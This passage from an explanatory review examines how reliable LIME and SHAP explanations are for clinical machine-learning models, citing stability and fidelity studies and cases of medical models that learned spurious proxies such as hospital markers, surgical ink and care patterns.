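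Even the sign of a weight can depend on the kernel. In a hypothetical model, asthma lowers the risk by 0.05 when oxygen is low and raises it by 0.10 when oxygen is normal. For a patient with low oxygen, LIME's weight for asthma would be −0.0125 with the original kernel and +0.025 with equal sample weights. Garreau and von Luxburg observed a sign change with a non-linear model trained on wine data and called it worrying.

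They advise using a wide kernel and consider the default satisfactory. This is a reasonable way to get stable numbers, because in the software a very narrow kernel gives the samples so little weight that the ridge step shrinks every bar towards zero. But a wider kernel also makes the explanation less specific to the patient.

The spread of the samples raises the same problem. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) created artificial data with eight features. Three of the features sorted the cases into six groups, and each group had its own three features that decided the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. LIME tended to pick the grouping features, and in several groups it favored these over the features that decided the label there. For one of these cases, they then drew the samples from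 a range ten times narrower, and LIME recovered the correct three features. They could tell which setting worked because they had written the rules themselves, but a hospital has no known rules to check LIME's output against.

### Two kidney measures that rise together

Creatinine and urea are waste products that the kidneys remove from the blood, so both usually rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose every patient in the training data has either normal values of both or high values of both. The table shows three hypothetical models of the risk of death, with LIME's weights for a patient whose values are both high. The sample weights follow the same rule as in the worked case.

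| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, both normal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk, both high | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Risk, only creatinine high | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Risk, only urea high | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| LIME's weight for high creatinine | +0.30 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| LIME's weight for high urea | 0 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

The three models make the same prediction for every patient in the data, so testing them on held-out patients from the same source could not distinguish them. Their LIME lists still differ because LIME changes creatinine and urea independently, which creates artificial patients for whom the models' predictions differ. Model C's list would surprise a kidney specialist because it makes high creatinine appear to lower the risk of death, but every comparison behind creatinine's weight involves a patient who isn't in the data.

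Half of the combinations in this example are impossible. If the example used quartiles and the two measures always fell in the same one, 12 of the 16 equally likely combinations would never occur in a real patient. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that LIME's samples do not preserve even a strong correlation in the training data.

The weights do describe the three models correctly, which may be useful because urea can rise by itself, for example after bleeding in the stomach. A patient like that would get a risk of 0.10 from Model A and 0.60 from Model C, and a reader of LIME's lists would have some warning of the difference. But it would be a mistake to read the weights as three findings about kidney disease.

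Developers could make the samples realistic by changing creatinine whenever urea changes, but urea would then seem to matter to Model A, which ignores it. One version of SHAP accounts for correlations in this way, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that it can give large attributions to features irrelevant to the model. Developers therefore have to choose between unrealistic samples and explanations that credit features the model doesn't use.

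Another option is to treat the two measures as one component. If LIME switched them together, "kidney function" would get +0.30 in all three models, but nobody could see which measure the model used. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard feature attributions fail for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

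### Which methods the impossibility theorems cover

Clinicians may also want to know what the model would predict if a value were a little higher or lower. Bilodeau and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, proved that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing at this question. The family consists of methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases.
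- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have got from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

A model with one feature, blood pressure, shows how the proof works. Any complete method must give blood pressure an attribution equal to the patient's predicted risk minus the average. If the patient's risk is 0.30 and the average is 0.20, the attribution is +0.10. Two models could share these figures even if risk rises with blood pressure near the patient's value in one and falls there in the other, because the rest of the second curve can be adjusted to keep the average at 0.20. The attribution is +0.10 for both, so a clinician can't tell from it whether a higher blood pressure would raise or lower the prediction.

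Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart. They state the result in the language of diagnostic tests. For any rule that uses only the attributions to decide between the two behaviours,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which is already the best trade-off this inequality allows.

The theorem applies only when the feature varies continuously and some comparison cases lie outside the neighbourhood in question. The model must also come from a family flexible enough for its predictions to vary freely away from the case, as those of reasonably complex neural networks do. Linear models don't meet that condition, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. The theorem's sensitivity and specificity are worst-case figures over all models in the family, so a skeptic could object that training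 rarely produces such awkward curves. Bilodeau and colleagues show that even for a family of very simple curves, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average.

LIME's weights don't add up in the way completeness requires, so Bilodeau and colleagues list it among the methods the theorem doesn't cover. This exemption doesn't show that LIME works. For images, the exemption is narrow because LIME's weights can resemble sums of integrated gradients, which the theorem does cover.

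Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues give a rough idea of how well LIME works in practice. They trained neural networks on five tables and three sets of images, changed individual features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions could predict how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME did much better than guessing in some of the tests on tables and no better in others, and no method clearly beat guessing on images. None of the tables held patient data. Their version of LIME also differed from the default, as it used 100 samples drawn close to the case, no quartiles, and single pixels instead of patches. The results may therefore not apply directly to a clinical LIME chart, but they do suggest that LIME's success varies from one dataset to the next. Bilodeau and colleagues say that without strong additional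 knowledge of the data and the model, one cannot know in advance whether LIME will work.

The paper's medical example involves SHAP. A 2021 study of cancer trials treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. A value near zero isn't enough to support that conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

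### Why a weight is not the effect of treatment

Even a perfect account of how the model responds would not answer the clinician's causal question. The kidney example shows the difference between the three quantities involved.

A model's response is the change in its output when someone edits the record. Changing creatinine from high to normal while leaving urea unchanged lowers the predicted risk by 0.30 in Model A and 0.15 in Model B, and raises it by 0.20 in Model C. Anyone with access to a model can measure its response by running it on the record before and after the edit.

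The association in the data is the difference in death rates between patients with high and normal creatinine. If the models' predicted risks match the death rates, this difference is 30 percentage points whichever model the hospital buys. Anyone can calculate it from the patient table without a model.

The effect of treatment is what would happen to this patient if a doctor intervened, and it depends on how the intervention works. Eating less cooked meat can lower creatinine slightly without repairing the kidneys. A drug that restored kidney function might lower creatinine, urea and the risk of death together. Estimating the effect requires a trial, or a study that carefully accounts for the other differences between treated and untreated patients.

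A LIME weight estimates how the model's output responds to a change in one feature, averaged over altered copies of the patient's data. It would estimate the effect of treatment only if the model had captured the causal relationship and the altered copies matched what treatment does. LIME does not check either condition.

Garreau and von Luxburg recall a pneumonia model, described by other researchers in 2015, that assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma, probably because these patients received the quickest treatment. The model's response to asthma and the association in the data may both have been real, but neither would show that asthma itself lowers the risk. A hospital that treated asthma patients less urgently because of the prediction would have put them in danger.

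### What an auditor can do with the weights

Garreau and von Luxburg draw a more hopeful lesson from the same model. Someone who explained a few of its predictions could notice that asthma lowers the predicted risk and stop the hospital from using the model. An auditor would only need to know how the word "asthma" in a record affects the prediction, not how asthma affects patients, so a LIME weight doesn't have to measure a causal effect for this purpose.

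In theory, a column that the model ignores gets a weight of zero apart from noise, so a weight that stays clearly away from zero over many runs is good evidence that the model uses the column. A weight near zero is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, as the cancelled age groups showed. A clearly nonzero weight also doesn't prove that the feature matters for the patient whose prediction is being explained. In the worked case's model, asthma doesn't change the prediction for a patient with normal oxygen, but LIME with the original kernel would still give asthma a weight of −0.0375 because some of the altered copies have low oxygen.

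Zhang and colleagues tried an audit of this kind on COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They had no access to the system, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk categories and ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk cases. Race and age were consistently among the top five features. Zhang and colleagues conclude that COMPAS probably uses demographic features and deserves further investigation. The call for investigation is better supported than the claim about demographic features, because the random forest had race as an input and could have used it as a stand-in for something correlated with race that COMPAS uses.

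An auditor with access to the model can test a suspect feature more directly by changing it repeatedly and watching the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. If that limit is one unit of output per unit of input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting a response of at least 0.01 to changes of up to 0.05 in a single feature, using five random trials. The test never gives a false alarm when the model doesn't respond. The number of model runs needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. Detecting a response to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray at a rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, as many as four default LIME explanations of tabular data, but the auditor chooses beforehand what to test.

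## Tests of whether LIME explanations are faithful and repeatable

Researchers can test whether a LIME explanation matches what the model does (fidelity) and whether a second run gives the same explanation (stability). Neither test relies on people's opinions of the explanation. Fidelity matters more but is harder to test, because the tester needs to know which inputs the model uses.

### Recovering the features of a readable model

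In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by testing LIME on models that people can read. They trained models to label reviews as positive or negative, using 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs. One model was a sparse logistic regression, which ignores most words and adds up weights for the rest. The other was a decision tree. They trained both so that no prediction used more than ten words, and they could see which words each model had used for each review. LIME then listed ten words per review. On average, its lists contained over 90% of the words the model had used, for both models and both sets of reviews.

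A simpler method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees. Removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, so it can pick up their combined effect.

The 90% figure is recall, the share of the words the model used that also appeared in LIME's explanation. If a model used only four words in a review, a ten-word explanation could include all four, plus six words the model ignored, and still get a perfect score. Recall also doesn't measure whether the weights had the right size or sign.

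The logistic regression is a linear model, so LIME's success on it is little evidence that it works on complex models. The tree is a harder test, but a list of ten words can still include every word the tree used. A neural network for intensive care may combine hundreds of inputs, so any ten-item list is incomplete, and there is no known set of correct features to score it against. On Zhang and colleagues' artificial data, LIME missed locally important features for both the random forest and gradient boosting, which also combines many trees.

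Ribeiro and colleagues ran one test on models too complex for people to interpret directly, including a forest of 1,000 trees. They randomly marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features from the review being classified. A simulated user then tried to identify these predictions from the LIME explanation alone. It subtracted the weights of the marked features and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME beat all three rival methods on every model.

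This test is better evidence for complex models because it checks the surrogate against the model's own behaviour. However, the rules favoured LIME over two of its rivals. Their feature lists had no weights, so the simulated user rejected a prediction whenever a marked feature appeared in the list. A surrogate can also pass this test with an inaccurate probability, because only a change of label counts.

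### Why a second run can give a different list

LIME's random sampling shifts the feature weights slightly on every run. These shifts don't matter much when one feature has a much larger weight than the rest. But two features with similar weights can swap ranks between runs, and if the list has room for only one of them, the swap changes which one is shown.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, demonstrate this with a very simple formula:

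output = x₁ + 0.75 x₂ + 0.70 x₃

The inputs are independent and the output has no noise. In repeated draws of 1,000 samples, the Lasso, the selection method in the original LIME paper, always added x₁ first, but it added x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs. A list of two features would leave out x₂ in those runs, although x₂ has more influence than x₃.

The problem gets worse as features are added or the kernel narrows. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a certain number of samples is enough for a stable explanation, and that number grows more than 16-fold with each extra feature. The equivalent number in *What does LIME really see in images?* grows much more slowly, but still more than 128-fold when the number of image patches doubles. Narrowing the kernel width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies either number by about 160,000, because most samples then carry almost no weight. These worst-case guarantees are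 a poor guide to how many samples a hospital would need.

### How much the lists vary for real patients

Most studies compare the feature lists from different runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Two lists of five features score 0.67 if they share four, 0.43 if they share three and 0.25 if they share two. The index does not account for the order of the features or the size and sign of their weights.

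Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, ran LIME ten times on a randomly chosen test patient from each of three public medical datasets, with the default 5,000 perturbed samples. They report the Jaccard distance, which the table converts to the Jaccard index by subtracting it from one.

| Dataset | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Liver disease | 0.82 | 0.45 |
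| Hepatitis | 0.84 | 0.61 |

LIME was much less stable for the neural networks, though all the models had over 90% accuracy. The test used only one patient per dataset, so it is hard to know how typical these numbers are.

Zhou and colleagues used more patients, running LIME 20 times on each of 50 patients from another breast cancer dataset, with a random forest as the model. The average index was 0.90 for the top feature alone and 0.80 for the top five, so two runs typically differed by one feature at most. For one patient, however, the index for the top five was only 0.59, and only three features appeared in all 100 runs.

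Their other experiment used intensive care records from MIMIC-III, a public database. They trained a neural network to predict sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate columns. When only the top feature is compared, the index is 1 if two runs agree and 0 if they don't. It averaged 0.54 over 50 patients, so two runs had the same top feature only about half the time. For the top five features, the average was 0.34, which corresponds to between two and three features in common.

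A clinician who saw two such lists for the same patient would have good reason to ignore both. However, the experiment was hard for LIME. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 perturbed samples, a fifth of the package's default for tabular data. Many of the 600 columns must also be near-duplicates, such as a patient's temperature at one hour and the next, so some of the differences between lists may have mattered little medically.

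LIME is sometimes stable. Zhang and colleagues ran it 100 times on a newsgroup post about cryptography and got the same three words every time. The features it listed for COMPAS risk scores also hardly varied. Stability depends on the model and the case, so a developer can't assume that if one patient's explanation is stable, the next patient's will be too.

### Repairs and what they cost

Reusing the same random samples hides the uncertainty in a LIME explanation without reducing it. Researchers have proposed three better solutions: replacing the random samples with data from real patients, drawing more samples when the existing ones don't give a clear result, and reporting the uncertainty alongside the weights.

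Zafar and Khan's method, DLIME, uses real patients' records. It sorts the training patients into clusters with similar records, finds the training patient most like the new one, and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs for everyone in that patient's cluster. None of these steps is random, so ten runs gave identical lists of features on all three datasets.

But any method without randomness would get a perfect score on this test, including one that printed the same list for every patient. Zafar and Khan did not test whether DLIME's lists were more faithful than LIME's. They divided each dataset into only two clusters, so a patient's "neighbourhood" was one of two large groups. The hepatitis dataset had only 80 usable patients with 20 features each, which leaves very little data to fit a formula. Zhou and colleagues also note that there may be no training patients close to the new one,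 and that DLIME needs access to the training data, which a hospital that buys a model may not have.

Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, still draws random samples but uses a statistical test to determine how many. At each step, the Lasso adds the feature that correlates most strongly with what the formula hasn't yet explained. S-LIME compares this feature with the runner-up and estimates the chance that a new set of samples would reverse their order. If the chance is too high, it draws more samples and starts again. Halving the gap between the two features' correlations roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. If the correlations were equal, the test might never finish, so the user sets a maximum number of samples.

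S-LIME raised the average index for the top five features from 0.80 to 0.84 on the breast cancer data and from 0.34 to 0.99 on the sepsis data. The gain was small for breast cancer because Zhou and colleagues capped the samples at 10,000. For sepsis they allowed 100,000, which required 100 times as many model runs as the LIME explanations used for comparison. S-LIME addresses only variation from sampling, so a different kernel width can still produce a different list of features, even though each list would be repeatable.

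*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents BayesLIME, which gives each feature's weight a credible interval, a range that contains the weight with a stated probability. In one example from the COMPAS data, the intervals overlapped after 100 perturbed samples, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. After 2,000 samples, they were narrow enough to show that being female mattered most.

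BayesLIME can also estimate how many more samples an explanation needs. For 95% certainty, the formula is:

extra samples = 4s² / [π̄ × (W / 1.96)²] − S

- S is the number of samples drawn so far.
- s² is the surrogate's average squared error on those samples, after weighting.
- π̄ is the average sample weight.
- W is the margin of error the user will accept. (Slack and colleagues call it the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the middle to one end.)

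Suppose a first batch of 200 samples gives s² = 0.01 and π̄ = 0.5. BayesLIME would need about 570 more samples to estimate each weight to within two percentage points of risk, or about 2,870 more to estimate it to within one point. A user could therefore decide in advance whether a precise explanation is worth the computing time.

Slack and colleagues report that their explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP. None of the datasets they name is clinical. Each BayesLIME interval is centered on the weight LIME would calculate from the same samples, so adding intervals can't by itself make the weights more stable. The improvement presumably comes from drawing more samples or choosing them better.

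BayLIME, a different method with a similar name, adds prior knowledge to the calculation from sources such as other explanation methods. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the resulting explanations are more consistent and depend less on the kernel width, and that they have better fidelity than those from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. However, the prior knowledge pulls every run in the same direction, so if it is wrong, the explanations will be more consistent but worse.

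### Stable lists that misdescribe the model

These repairs can make LIME's weights more precise without making them right for the patient. In the worked case of the woman with fever, low oxygen and asthma, LIME gave low oxygen a weight of +0.1875, but switching off her low oxygen would change the model's prediction by only 0.15. With enough samples, a BayesLIME interval would narrow around 0.1875 and exclude 0.15. Slack and colleagues prove that, in general, unlimited samples remove the uncertainty about the weights but not the error from using a linear formula. BayesLIME estimates that error separately, so a display would have to show both the uncertainty and the error to avoid misleading its readers.

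A different weakness of DLIME is that it uses only real patients, so it would give the same list for all three hypothetical kidney models. LIME can distinguish these models by using artificial patients.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They show that S-LIME gives repeatable lists for the sepsis network, but warn that a linear formula with a few features may not be suitable for a network of that kind. They also tested S-LIME on a mathematical function whose correct ranking of features they could work out, but in their table of results they compare the runs with each other, not with the correct ranking.

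A developer can also build a model that stays biased while its LIME explanations look harmless.

### When LIME and SHAP disagree

Another common check compares LIME with SHAP. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) trained five types of model on data from 615 people to distinguish healthy donors from patients with hepatitis, fibrosis or cirrhosis. He then counted how many of SHAP's top five features were also in LIME's top five for each model and stage.

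| Model | Donor | Hepatitis | Fibrosis | Cirrhosis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.50 |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 |
| XGBoost | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.50 |
| LightGBM | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Random forest | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The overall average is 3.35 out of five. There were only 12 features to choose from, so two random lists of five would share about two.

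These figures don't show how often the methods disagree about the same patient, because each LIME list explains one typical patient at one stage, while the SHAP list for each model pools 50 people and all four stages. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from this mismatch. For the cirrhosis patient, LIME put albumin in the top five for every model, but albumin is missing from the pooled SHAP lists for four of them. When Alalawi calculated SHAP for cirrhosis alone, albumin was among the top three features in all three tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM and random forest). A fair comparison would probably have found closer agreement for cirrhosis.

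Alalawi also fixed the random draw and acknowledges that he did not measure how much LIME's lists would vary otherwise. Some of the disagreement could therefore be sampling noise. One LIME explanation of the LightGBM model took about 0.07 seconds, so repeating it 20 times would have taken less than two seconds.

Imbalanced data may add to the instability. Alalawi cites a 2025 study of UK lung cancer records by Rai and colleagues, who found that both SHAP and LIME became less consistent as the imbalance between classes grew. Alalawi's own dataset has about 26 donors for every patient with fibrosis.

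Other studies from 2026 measured agreement between methods with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Their results range from almost no agreement to close agreement. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles a feature's values among the patients. The highest correlation between any two methods was 0.11. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which studied eye movements, not clinical decisions, found a correlation between SHAP and LIME of 0.83 for a random forest and 0.24 for a single decision tree. The decision tree result is surprising because LIME did well on decision trees in 2016. But the gaze study compares LIME's explanations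 of individual cases with an overall SHAP ranking, so a low correlation doesn't show that either method is wrong.

### What agreement would prove

*Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, also from 2026, found that SHAP and LIME gave the same top three features: ejection fraction (a measure of how well the heart pumps), diabetes and age. The paper presents this agreement as strong evidence that these are the core predictors whatever the explanation method. The agreement makes it more likely that the model relies on these features, but it doesn't show that the model is right to do so. If a model relied mainly on patient ID numbers, two faithful explanations would both rank the ID number first.

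SHAP and LIME are also less independent than they look. Slack and colleagues explain that KernelSHAP, a common way of calculating SHAP, fits the same kind of weighted linear formula as LIME and differs mainly in the sample weights. *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* notes about its own results that some agreement between the two methods is built in when the model is linear. Agreement still isn't guaranteed. In Alalawi's study, SHAP and LIME overlapped least for logistic regression and the support vector machine, both of which he explained with KernelSHAP.

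The worked case shows that agreement can prove little. The table and the SHAP values both compare the patient with the same baseline, someone who has none of the three findings.

| Finding | Effect of switching it off alone | LIME, original kernel | LIME, equal sample weights | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Low oxygen | +0.15 | +0.1875 | +0.225 | +0.225 |
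| Asthma | −0.15 | −0.1125 | −0.075 | −0.075 |

With the original kernel, LIME ranks fever first and SHAP ranks low oxygen first, although each method correctly calculates what it is designed to calculate. Weighting all samples equally makes the two agree perfectly, but LIME then matches the model's response for this patient less closely. A study that chose its kernel width to maximise agreement with SHAP would have picked the worse of the two LIME explanations.

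## Medical models found to rely on spurious proxies

A medical model can learn a spurious proxy from the care patients received, the way a hospital made its images, the outcome developers chose to predict, or signs of who the patients are. The proxy's source largely determines which checks can find it.

### Care that patients received

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tested a less accurate program that produced its model as readable rules. One of these rules contained the asthma pattern that Garreau and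 von Luxburg recall: patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule. They thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

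The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma column or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one coefficient.

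For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted a GA2M, which adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so that people can inspect every part of the model. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but recommend checking this before editing the model.

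A test on held-out patients would not have exposed the asthma rule, because those patients had received the same care. Data from another hospital would not have helped much either if its doctors also sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Nobody can say how many deaths the rule would have caused, because the records contain little evidence of what happens to asthma patients with pneumonia who stay at home.

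Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In the slides for a talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, whereas doctors are deciding what that care should be.

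Blood tests contain similar traces of care. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 types of laboratory test among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They asked whether the result of a test or its timing was better at predicting who would be alive three years later. These are some of their figures for white blood cell counts:

| Result | Time of the test | Three-year survival |
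|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low | at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| High | at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

A normal result on this test at 4 am is a worse sign than an abnormal one at 4 pm because doctors seldom order it in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%). For another 36 tests, neither timing nor result improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Including these tests lowers the share to 56%.

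Agniel and colleagues built simple models to study this question, so their paper shows how strong the proxy can be but doesn't show a clinical product using it. They also regard timing as useful information, which it is for predicting survival at the same two hospitals, but it would be misleading at a hospital that draws everyone's blood at 4 am. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, notes that hospitals collect blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round. It also describes researchers who attributed a daily rise and fall in critically ill patients' glucose to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the pattern to more frequent sampling of the sicker patients.

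The number of tests a patient has can also indicate how ill they are. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied a sample of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those with severe illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest.

Some developers now check for this problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* presents a model based on 39 laboratory measurements, and lists frequent testing of sicker patients and testing on suspicion among its sources of bias. The developers fill in missing values before making a prediction, but acknowledge that the model can still partly detect which tests doctors ordered. They ran control analyses to measure how much this contributes.

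### How the hospital made the image

An X-ray can show which hospital took it, and pneumonia is much more common in some hospitals' X-rays than in others'. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, probably because most came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department and because the labels included possible cases. The figure was 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in a network of Indiana hospitals.

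A neural network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 was less impressive than it looked, because a ranking that ignored the images and put every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone.

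To test whether networks were exploiting the difference between hospitals, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each set. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
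|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the differences between the hospitals grew, the network did better on those hospitals' own patients and worse on patients in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise, but it is hard to think of another explanation for the whole pattern.

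Another network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Other parts of the image also revealed the source. When Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

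Training a model for just one hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use location as a proxy for the disease. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the emergency department's X-rays had black and white reversed.

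Data from other hospitals can expose a proxy only if the proxy stops working there. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which are used to treat a collapsed lung and often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition. A network that learned to detect the tube might do well at every hospital where it was tested on treated patients. In an emergency department, it could miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis but have no tube yet.

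If developers know about a proxy, they can train a model to ignore it. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, did this for the direction of the X-ray beam, which can pass through the chest from front to back or back to front. Their pneumonia model did better than a standard model on outside hospital data.

Surgical ink allowed a cleaner test, because researchers could photograph the same patient with and without the proxy. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking the skin with violet ink. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. They then ran all the pictures through a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. Converted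 from percentages to patients, the results were:

| Photograph | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

Heat maps linked the false alarms to the ink, but the paired photographs, with and without ink, are much stronger evidence. The AUC alone would have given a hospital little idea of how many healthy people the network was flagging, since it fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was common in the melanoma photographs used for training. The network did better on cropped photographs than on unmarked ones, so other things around the mole may also have caused errors.

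Early COVID-19 detectors had an even easier proxy to learn, because their developers took the positive and negative X-rays from different sources. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a rebuilt version of such a detector. Its 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from NIH, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on outside data, even though those positive and negative X-rays came from a single region.

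DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to find out why. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should, but many highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image or the shoulders. The researchers then edited the X-rays to test whether these features affected the predictions. In one pair of X-rays, one positive for COVID-19 and one negative, replacing the negative X-ray's marker with the positive one's multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The reverse swap divided the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each direction. Four of these raised the negative X-ray's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's odds as much.

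They also warn against relying too heavily on tests with data from other hospitals. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original one. If men are more likely to test positive in both places, a COVID-19 detector could get part of its score at the new hospital from recognising men.

Some image proxies, such as sharpness and contrast, aren't confined to one part of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used models that each detect one suspicious property. In COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 images, these models could tell positive from negative X-rays by sharpness alone or by contrast alone. They couldn't do so in three datasets curated by medical professionals, although those datasets could still contain other proxies.

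More recent work tries to catch such differences before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names spurious proxies as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models. It presents AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises a large collection of X-rays and suggests which ones a person should check. It also cautions that adding more data does not necessarily help. More X-rays from the same two sources would have the same differences between them.

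### Health-care cost in place of illness

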